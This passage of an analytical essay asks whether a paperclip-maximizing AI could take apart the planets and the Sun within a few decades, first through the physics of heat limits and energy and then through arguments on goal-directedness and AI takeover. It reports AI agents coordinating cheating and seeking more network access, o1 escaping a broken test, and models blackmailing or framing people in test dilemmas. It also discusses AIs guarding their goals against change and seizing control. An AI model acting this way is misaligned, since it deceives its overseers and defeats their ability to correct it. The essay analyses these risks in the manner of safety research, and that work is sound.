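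| Surface temperature | Heat the planet can radiate | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10²¹ watts | 50 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10²⁰ watts | 170 years |
| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ watts | 840 years |
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts | 13,000 years |

Mercury shrinks as it comes apart, so it has less and less surface to radiate heat from. Allowing for this multiplies each time in the table by 5/3, so 170 years becomes 280 and 840 becomes 1,400.

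The 170-year estimate is also optimistic in assuming only one joule of heat per joule of lifting. In the original plan, nine tenths of the energy goes into something other than lifting. If all of that became heat on Mercury, the job would take 1,500 years. But the factories could do much of the processing in orbit, where it is easier to get rid of heat.

At 3,000 K, the growing swarm would reach the heat limit about five years before the planned finish. Less than 1% of Mercury would be gone by then, and adding collectors would no longer speed up the work.

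Those last years look difficult even without the heat. If nearly the whole planet leaves in four years, the ground has to sink an average of 1.7 kilometres a day, taking all the digging and launching equipment down with it.

### Lighter collectors and asteroids

The AI might not need much of Mercury to build the swarm. A collector weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre is as heavy as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves thought a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts, was more likely. An iron film that thin weighs about 8 grams per square metre, and today's solar sails already weigh 1 to 10 grams per square metre, according to *Slysh haloes* (2026).

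A complete sphere of this film at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have 0.1% of the planet's mass. If half of the rock is unusable, the machines have to lift 0.2% of Mercury, plus more for the struts and power equipment. Under the same heat limit, lifting 0.2% takes about three years at 2,000 K, or 45 years at 1,000 K. So the AI could capture nearly all the Sun's output before heat becomes a serious obstacle, provided some of its machinery can work on ground as hot as lava.

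Asteroids avoid most of that problem. When heat from lifting material limits the speed, the time needed to take a body apart grows with the cube of its radius, for a given density and surface temperature. A body a tenth as wide therefore takes a thousandth of the time. The AI could take apart an asteroid 100 kilometres across in about a year with its surface at only 400 K. Lifting the material would take so little energy that refining the metal would produce most of the heat, and the AI could spread the refineries out in space.

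The asteroid belt gets about a fiftieth of the sunlight Mercury does, so growth there would start more slowly, but it contains enough material for a swarm. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (Pinault, Lacki and colleagues, 2026) puts the lightest possible swarm at 0.8 grams per square metre. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, such a swarm would weigh 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, about a fifth of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. A swarm closer in would need less.

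The collectors also have to avoid hitting each other. *Dust to Dust* (2026) calculates that a full swarm on random orbits would destroy itself almost immediately if nobody steered it, because each collision produces fragments that cause more collisions. An AI would presumably steer the swarm, and careful design could make this easier. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds that light reflectors can hold a stable arrangement without active control, and suggests stacking their orbits in parallel so that they don't cross. A single solid shell would be much worse. *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) shows that nothing would keep it centred, so a small push could eventually send it drifting into the Sun.

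Light collectors therefore seem to solve the power problem, but nearly all the material for paperclips is still inside the planets. The asteroid belt has only about 0.04% of the Earth's mass. A finished swarm of collectors would give the AI plenty of energy to lift the planets' material, but the heat limit would still apply to every tonne.

### Keeping the heat off the planet

The most direct solution is to waste less energy. If the machines on Mercury gave off only a tenth as much energy in heat as they spent lifting material, the 840 years at 2,000 K would fall to 84. Armstrong and Sandberg cite electromagnetic launchers that could in theory be close to 100% efficient, but these need superconductors, which today have to be kept very cold, and that would be hard on molten rock.

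The removed material can absorb some of the heat. Rock takes up about 500 joules per kilogram for each degree of warming, so rock that leaves 1,500 degrees hotter carries away 750,000 joules per kilogram. That is about a seventh of the average energy needed to lift a kilogram off Mercury, but only 2% of the energy needed on Earth. Storing the heat underground first doesn't change the total, and it is slow because heat spreads only about 25 metres into rock in ten years.

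Radiators raised above the surface could shed much more heat. If as much energy became waste heat as went into lifting material, taking Mercury apart in thirty years would produce 1.9 × 10²¹ watts of heat. Radiators at 1,000 K would need about 220 times Mercury's surface area, with both sides of each panel radiating. At a kilogram per square metre, they would have only a twenty-millionth of the planet's mass.

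The main difficulty is therefore moving the heat to the radiators, not the radiators' weight. Every 120 square metres of Mercury's surface would produce as much heat as a large nuclear power station, and pipes would have to carry all of it upwards while the ground sank. With the same thirty-year deadline, every six or seven square metres of the Earth's surface would produce that much heat.

A more promising idea is to do the lifting from space. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests throwing material only a few hundred metres up, where a massive cup-shaped satellite sweeps past and catches it. The collision turns about half of the energy into heat, but that heat ends up in the satellite, which can radiate it away from the planet. Nobody has worked out how large the satellites would have to be to survive, or how soon they could make another pass.

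The AI could also boil the planet instead of using machines at the surface. At 97,000 K the average iron atom moves at 6 kilometres a second, faster than Mercury's escape velocity of 4.3. Mirrors, which the essay suggests using to heat the planet, can't make anything hotter than the surface of the Sun, about 5,800 K. At that temperature the average iron atom moves at 1.5 kilometres a second, and few atoms are fast enough to escape. Powerful lasers could make the planet hotter. The AI would then have to collect the vapour as it spread around the Sun.

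The essay also suggests shining the Sun's entire output on one edge of Mercury until the planet spins itself apart, which would take about 11 years. But light carries very little momentum for its energy. In 11 years the Sun gives off about 70,000 times Mercury's binding energy, so if the planet absorbed even a thousandth of the light, it would boil long before it spun fast enough to break up.

So the heat limit is an obstacle to one kind of machinery, and physics doesn't rule out the alternatives. But the original plan was only a sketch, and the alternatives are much less developed than that.

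### From Mercury to the Sun

The binding-energy formula also works for the other planets, with masses and diameters like those in the University of Central Florida's *Appendix F*. The third column shows how long the Sun takes to give off that much energy. The last column shows the heat limit, assuming that the surface is at 3,000 K and that as much energy turns into heat as goes into lifting material. It ignores the planet's shrinking as material is removed.

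| Body | Binding energy (joules) | Time at full solar output | Time at the heat limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 hours | 170 years |
| Mars | 4.9 × 10³⁰ | 3.6 hours | 230 years |
| Venus | 1.6 × 10³² | 5 days | 2,400 years |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10³² | 7 days | 3,000 years |
| Uranus | 1.2 × 10³⁴ | 1 year | 10,000 years |
| Neptune | 1.7 × 10³⁴ | 1.4 years | 15,000 years |
| Saturn | 2.2 × 10³⁵ | 19 years | 36,000 years |
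| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10³⁶ | 170 years | 230,000 years |
| Sun | 2.3 × 10⁴¹ | 19 million years | – |

Taking apart all four rocky planets requires as much energy as the Sun puts out in 12 days, so energy is hardly a constraint once the swarm exists. Heat is a far tighter limit, and it gets tighter for larger planets because binding energy grows much faster than surface area.

Jupiter alone would take longer than "a few decades" even if the AI used every watt the Sun produces and wasted none of it.

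The Sun would take much longer to dismantle than the planets. Its matter is concentrated towards the centre, so the uniform-density formula gives too low a figure, and Wright puts the time at about 30 million years. Practical methods would be slower. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) discusses heating small patches of the solar surface until gas escapes. Removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year this way would use about 1% of the Sun's output. Using the whole output would make removal a hundred times faster, and removing all of the Sun's mass would then take 400 million years.

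### Dyson's 800 years

The physicist Freeman Dyson introduced the swarm in a short 1960 paper, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*. He wrote that disassembling and rearranging a planet the size of Jupiter would take about 10⁴⁴ ergs. That is 10³⁷ joules, or 800 years of the Sun's output, nearly five times the figure in the table.

Dyson didn't show the calculation, but several things could account for part of the gap. Jupiter is denser towards its centre, which raises its binding energy by perhaps a quarter and the estimate to a little over 200 years. Notes from the University of Maryland use a rougher formula that leaves out the factor of 3/5, which gives about 300 years. Dyson also wanted to rearrange the material into a shell at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, but changing its orbit would add at most about a fifth. 10⁴⁴ is also a round number.

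None of these comes to 800 years unless some energy is wasted. If only a fifth of the energy went into lifting, 170 years would become 860. Robert Bradbury, who studied planetary disassembly in the 1990s and whose unpublished analysis inspired the Mercury plan, gave about 600 years for Jupiter and 60 for Saturn. Those figures would fit an efficiency of around 30%. I'd treat 170 years as a minimum that no real machinery would achieve, and something like Dyson's figure as a fair guess for machinery that works well.

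Bradbury also thought that dismantling Mercury would take about 11 days. Leitl (1999), in *SPACE*, replied that Mercury's surface was already hot for machines, and that the hard part was dispersing a planet without making its material unusable. If the work produced as much waste heat as the energy needed to lift the material away, an 11-day schedule would raise the surface to about 26,000 K.

*IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) concludes that construction would probably take much longer than a thousand years. Dyson's figure of 800 years assumes that the builders already collect the whole solar output, but at the start they would have only the sunlight falling on a planet. Starting with Mercury or the asteroids largely solves this problem, because a small body can supply the material for the first collectors, which then power the work on larger bodies. But even the whole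 solar output is too little to take Jupiter apart in a few decades.

### Burning the giant planets

The AI might be able to get its energy by fusing hydrogen and helium, which make up most of the giant planets, instead of relying on sunlight. Harry estimates that these planets contain 3.8 × 10²⁶ kilograms of usable fuel, which could release 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules. That is about 20,000 times the energy needed to take all four planets apart.

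Harry's reactors would float 6,500 kilometres deep in Jupiter's atmosphere and turn helium and hydrogen into nitrogen at about 100 million degrees. Nobody has built anything like them. Harry also wanted them to provide the Earth with artificial sunlight for nine quadrillion years.

Even if such reactors worked, burning the fuel quickly would bring back the heat problem on a larger scale. Taking Jupiter apart in thirty years would require 2.2 × 10²⁷ watts of lifting power, almost six times the Sun's output. If an equal amount of heat left through Jupiter's surface, the surface would be at 28,000 K, nearly five times as hot as the Sun's. Radiators at 1,000 K would need almost half the area of a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance.

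That much radiator is not obviously impossible for a civilisation that has already built a full swarm. At a kilogram per square metre, it would have about a quarter of the Moon's mass. But the civilisation would also need a way to carry six Suns' worth of heat out of a planet with no solid surface, and I know of no design for that.

### How much could become steel

Ordinary paperclips are steel, which is nearly all iron. Iron makes up about 32% of the Earth's mass, or 1.9 × 10²⁴ kilograms, which is enough for about 2 × 10²⁷ one-gram paperclips. To make them in thirty years, the AI would need the equivalent of 170 million billion factories, each producing a million paperclips a day.

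Other bodies contain much less iron for their size. Pinault and colleagues put everything heavier than helium at 1.4% of the Sun's mass, and about a tenth of that is iron. Jupiter's iron is too deep to measure. If iron made up the same share of Jupiter as it does of the Sun, Jupiter would contain slightly more iron than the Earth. It probably contains a few times that amount, because it is richer in heavy elements than the Sun.

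| Body | Share that is iron | One-gram clips |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | up to 70% | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Earth | 32% | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Jupiter | 0.13% or more | at least 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Sun | 0.13% | 2.6 × 10³⁰ |

The share for Mercury comes from Armstrong and Sandberg and covers all its metal, which they describe as mainly iron or iron oxides.

Jupiter is a very poor source of iron, because taking it apart requires about 9,000 times as much energy as taking the Earth apart and yields perhaps a few times as much iron. The Sun has far more iron than all the planets combined, but iron makes up less than 0.2% of its mass.

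How much of the rest the AI could use depends on what it accepts as a paperclip. If aluminium, plastic and glass clips are as good as steel ones, it could use nearly all of the Earth. It still couldn't bend a clip out of hydrogen, which makes up most of Jupiter and the Sun.

In principle, the AI could make more iron by fusing lighter elements, as stars do near the end of their lives. Fusion releases energy all the way up to iron, and the AI would have far too much heat to get rid of to do this quickly. Turning Jupiter's hydrogen and helium into iron would release about 1.2 × 10⁴² joules. Spread over thirty years, that would average about three million times the Sun's output. If the AI could get rid of heat only as fast as the Sun does now, the job would take about 100 million years.

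### What fits into a few decades

None of this affects the control reading, and physics would allow the AI to go well beyond it. A thin-film swarm made from asteroids or a small part of Mercury needs no impossible materials and little lifting, so it could plausibly be finished within a few decades if automated industry grew as fast in space as it might on Earth.

Taking apart all four rocky planets by that deadline is possible but looks unlikely. At the 3,000 K limit, with machinery that produces as much heat as lifting work, the AI could remove about 0.6% of the Earth in thirty years, or half the mass of the Moon. To remove the whole planet in that time, machinery on it would have to produce less than 1% as much heat as lifting work, or the AI would have to move nearly all of the heat-producing work into space. Mercury and Mars are easier, and the AI might finish one of them by the deadline.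 It is least likely to finish the Earth and Venus, which have more than 90% of the material. With much cruder methods, it could take all four apart in a few thousand years.

If "the Solar System" is taken literally to include the Sun, the AI could not quickly turn it all into paperclips. Dismantling the Sun in thirty years would take about a million times the Sun's power output, even without making any more iron, and nearly all the material recovered would be hydrogen and helium.

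## Whether an AI would pursue such a goal to the end

An AI would need a reason to start taking planets apart, and it would have to keep that reason until it finished, which could take centuries for even one planet. The usual argument that an AI could have and keep such a reason rests on two theses in Bostrom's 2012 paper. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that AIs with very different final goals would still pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and controlling more resources.

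### What the two theses establish

A program could predict how many paperclips would result from each possible plan, then carry out the plan with the highest number. If one line were changed so that it picked the lowest number, it would try to rid the world of paperclips, and its predictions would be just as good. So a very intelligent AI might understand that people find paperclips pointless, and that its designers never intended it to maximize them, and still choose the plan that makes the most.

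This shows that a paperclip maximizer is possible, which is all the orthogonality thesis claims, but not that one is likely. The imaginary program has a separate line for its goal, and today's AIs have nothing like that. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a neural network until its behaviour scores well, and this process produces both its abilities and any goals it has. Experiments are needed to find out which goals it produces.

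Instrumental convergence explains why harmless-looking goals can conflict. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could be happy with red cubes, but they would conflict if there weren't enough energy for both projects. An AI with an unbounded goal has a similar conflict with anyone who uses energy or matter for something else.

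A paperclip maximizer also has a reason to protect its goal. If someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and can see what he would do after taking it. Similarly, a maximizer would refuse a change to its goal because it would make fewer paperclips afterwards.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once suggested that a machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. The AI that helped prove it in 2026 did not take over any resources. This is only mildly reassuring, because the job ends when a proof-checker accepts the proof, and more computers add very little after that.

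The agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in 2026 are a better test. Because of a mistake, they had tasks that they couldn't solve honestly, and more than 1,200 of them used a secret message board to coordinate their cheating. They also worked hard to get better internet access. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that they often wanted such things because they might be useful to the group, even without a specific plan for using them. So instrumental convergence is real, and it can occur without a grand goal. But completing their tasks didn't require a planet's resources, and the agents had no evident use for that much.

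### Degrees of goal-directedness

Grace's main objection is that a system can push towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A better one might also open and close the windows. A system much further along this spectrum might upgrade the house, pay for research into heating, and build a mining empire to fund it all. Only systems near that extreme behave like a paperclip maximizer, and Grace doubts that an AI has to be one of them to be useful.

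A household robot could run on a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". With enough good rules, it would reliably tidy the house. It wouldn't look for strange new ways to make the house tidier, and none of its rules would lead it to redesign itself. An AI that works for Walmart might likewise make plans and forecast sales without considering nanotechnology that controls shoppers' brains.

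Customers may prefer an AI that is not an all-out maximizer. If such a maximizer tends to cause damage whenever its instructions are slightly wrong, it would be a bad product long before it could threaten the planet. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

Some people expect AIs to become maximizers anyway, because inconsistent preferences can make them lose money. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, doesn't mind whether it has bananas or oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It could pay a little for several swaps in a row and end up with the fruit it started with. A clever system would have reason to fix this, and a perfectly consistent one acts as if it were maximizing something.

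Grace replies that a system with inconsistent preferences may also make mistakes when it tries to fix them. If it decides to value oranges and pears equally, it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so its preferences can still be circular. She thinks such failures are probably rarer than successful repairs, but how fast a real system would become consistent is an empirical question. Even a perfectly consistent system could have only a limited goal, such as finishing today's work by five o'clock.

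The time horizon of a goal matters a great deal, because a player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game has no reason to save up for better chess training. People often plan a few years ahead but rarely a hundred, so companies may see little profit in AIs that care about the distant future. AIs might still develop such long-term goals by accident.

### One preference that never runs out

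Yudkowsky thinks that training pushes AIs towards the far end of Grace's spectrum. His Twitter thread *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, reposted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an early example. In an OpenAI security test, the o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text.

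Nobody had trained o1 specifically to do that. OpenAI had rewarded it for solving hard problems, which requires noticing errors, backing up and trying another approach. Those habits also got it past a broken test. Yudkowsky argues that an easygoing AI can't cure cancer, so companies will keep building more tenacious ones.

He and Soares add that an AI with many goals would always have a use for more resources if even one of those goals could never be fully satisfied. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of their book's online material, they compare the wish for oxygen with the wish to improve the world. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone stockpiles oxygen at home. The wish to improve the world has no limit, so a person with both wishes can always use more resources. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could always use more resources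 to defend it against anyone who might paint it blue.

Making an AI lazy might not help either, because a lazy AI could create another AI that isn't lazy. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* describes a very lazy person who gets the chance to create a hard-working servant, and creating the servant is the lazy thing to do.

Some odd preferences can be fully satisfied. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares some preferences that AIs might pick up with hunger, which is easy to satisfy today and compatible with being a good person. Almost anyone would steal to avoid starving, so societies try to make sure people can eat without stealing. Developers could similarly satisfy an AI's easily satisfied preferences, so that it has no need to escape their control. This would remove some motives for a takeover, but developers can't satisfy a preference that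 has no limit.

The reply to Grace therefore works if the AI has at least one open-ended preference about the world and acts on it consistently. Her household robot can clean well without having such a preference. Both sides also appeal to what companies will pay for, and both could be right, because a company wants an AI that is tenacious within its task and restrained outside it. The OpenAI agents were clearly better at pursuing their task than at showing restraint outside it.

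Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the result probably wouldn't be paperclips. They expect training to produce many strange preferences, so the AI would turn the planets into whatever best served the preferences that can never be fully satisfied.

### How trained values carry over

No AI has faced a takeover situation in training, so it matters whether values learned in one setting carry over to another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this with fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude could protect itself or its goal by blackmail, sabotage, or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained it further on various sets of text, measuring their size in tokens (words or pieces of words).

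| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in its answers | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The result in the last row is surprising because the AI only gave advice in that training. It faced no temptation and took no action itself, yet the training worked as well as 28 times as much practice on cases like the test. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered most. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

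Training on stories also helped. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the test as the start of a drama and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

Other results from 2026 suggest that the carry-over is hard to control. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical final training can adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on earlier. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied Google's Gemini, which had been trained partly on another model's answers. Removing certain examples from the training data didn't stop Gemini from blackmailing people in a contrived test,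 but having a different model answer the same prompts did. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the examples transferred the behavior.

OpenAI also reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour on a broad range of tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced this on one small open model and got much weaker results on others.

In December, Lindsey (2026) summarised Anthropic's experience more gloomily in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success in May, which came from trying many methods on older models and measuring a few kinds of misbehaviour. Checking the models is also becoming harder, because Anthropic's newest ones can solve more problems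 without writing down their reasoning.

Poor generalization is a problem for keeping an AI safe in new situations, but also for the paperclip claim, which requires a goal that carries over perfectly. If training instills good values only in some contexts, it may do the same with bad ones. An AI that pursues paperclips in some contexts and something else in others is closer to Grace's muddled systems than to a maximizer. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

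A paperclip maximizer that builds its own successors would have the same trouble as Anthropic in making sure that a new model has the intended goal. If it goes through 20 redesigns and each has a 95% chance of preserving the goal, the final version has only a 36% chance of still having it. If each redesign is 99% reliable, the chance is 82%. An AI that foresaw this might postpone improving itself until it had a better way to preserve its goal, which would slow the takeoff. But it might find one quickly, since it could be a much better researcher than the people who trained it.

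### Leaving the Earth some sunlight

Even an AI that kept its goal might spare the Earth. The planet catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and the AI would lose about that fraction of the solar output if its Dyson swarm left a moving hole to keep the Earth in daylight. Some people conclude that a superintelligence would leave us alone because the solar system is so big.

Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to spare Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which is about the same fraction as Earth's share of the sun's output. Arnault could easily afford to send it, but he won't, because he has no reason to. People also couldn't count on buying the sunlight. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at making everything, but only while the weaker side stays alive and keeps its land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived,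 but many were killed for glue because their work was worth less than their hay.

The hole that lets sunlight reach the Earth would also not be quite enough. A swarm inside the Earth's orbit would eventually give off almost all the energy it collected as waste heat, and the Earth would receive about as much of that heat as it now gets in sunlight. With both the sunlight and the waste heat, the Earth would warm by about 54 °C unless the AI put up a shield or pointed its radiators elsewhere. Either would take few resources compared with building the swarm, but the AI would have to want to do it.

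For a paperclip maximizer, the larger loss from sparing Earth would be the planet itself, which holds roughly half of the material in the four rocky planets. That loss is tiny only compared with the Sun or other stars.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. For an AI that expects to use many galaxies for billions of years, the delay would mean losing well under a billionth of everything it could have. A very slight wish to keep people alive would therefore be enough to stop its industry from killing them. That wish might come from training, or from trade with aliens who cared what had happened to us.

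Redwood Research guesses that such a wish is about 85% likely, with a 20% chance that it wouldn't be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that it saves most people from the AI's industry. Many could still die in the takeover itself. Overall, Redwood Research expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, with a 25% chance of extinction. One reader who accepted the basic argument put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%.

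Our treatment of animals is some evidence that an AI could care slightly about us. We spend far more than a millionth of our resources on protecting weaker animals, although evolution did not select for this. An AI trained on human writing and rewarded for being considerate might develop at least as much concern for us.

Yudkowsky and Soares are skeptical of this hope because they think an AI could care about humans a little without caring in the right way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they write that an AI might grant every human wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or might preserve people after editing them to suit its own taste. Even human conservationists might edit nature to remove its most painful parasites. They expect an AI's other preferences to distort its concern for us in the same way, so they think few kinds of slight caring would lead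 to a good future. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they accept that humans might survive but call extinction overwhelmingly more likely.

None of these probabilities comes from a measurement. Yudkowsky and Soares make a good case that an AI that cared slightly about people might not give them a good life. Their case that it would let everyone die is weaker, because several of their own examples have survivors. Redwood Research accepts that survival could be grim. For instance, the AI might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

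By definition, a pure paperclip maximizer places no value on saving anyone, so it would spare the Earth only if that led to more paperclips. Any hope that an AI would spare the Earth for people's sake therefore depends on it having goals besides making paperclips, as trained AIs probably would.

### Whether it would hurry

If the goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, one made in a thousand years counts as much as one made tomorrow. Waiting does reduce the possible total, because the Sun's unused light escapes and the expansion of the universe slowly carries galaxies out of reach. Redwood Research estimates that a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the total, so a century's delay loses less than a ten-millionth. If waiting a century raised the AI's chance of success by one percentage point, the gain would be at least 100,000 times the loss.

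The AI would have more reason to hurry if somebody might stop it. A one-in-a-million chance each year of being permanently stopped is an expected loss a thousand times larger than the loss from a year's delay. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a match for the first even if humanity isn't. So even a very patient maximizer would want to secure control quickly, if it could do so without too much risk of failure. This could mean killing people or taking away their computers, however little their sunlight was worth to it. Competition would add to the hurry, because if several AIs were racing to build industry and couldn't reach an agreement, one that slowed down to protect the Earth might lose its share.

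These motives for haste apply mainly to takeover and early expansion. An AI with rivals needs factories, energy and perhaps probes on their way to other stars. Paperclips can't defend anything or build more factories, so the AI would do better to make nearly all of them last.

Once the AI was safe from threats, it would also have good reasons to take the planets apart slowly. Cooler, more ordinary machinery might need thousands of years to dismantle Mercury instead of a few centuries, but it would produce just as many paperclips.

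An impatient AI best fits the claim's deadline. Suppose it values paperclips 10% less for each year it has to wait for them. While its industry doubles every year, it should keep building factories, because next year it could make twice as many clips, each worth 90% as much. Once growth falls below about 11% a year, it should start making clips. Clips that would take centuries to make are worth almost nothing to it. But neither of Bostrom's theses gives a reason to expect such impatience. Redwood Research also notes that impatient AIs would tend to care less about taking over and be more willing to accept a deal with humans.

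A patient maximizer might therefore take control within years but still have hardly any paperclips after a few decades. It would also be the kind of AI most likely to take the Sun apart eventually, since it wouldn't mind if the job took 400 million years.
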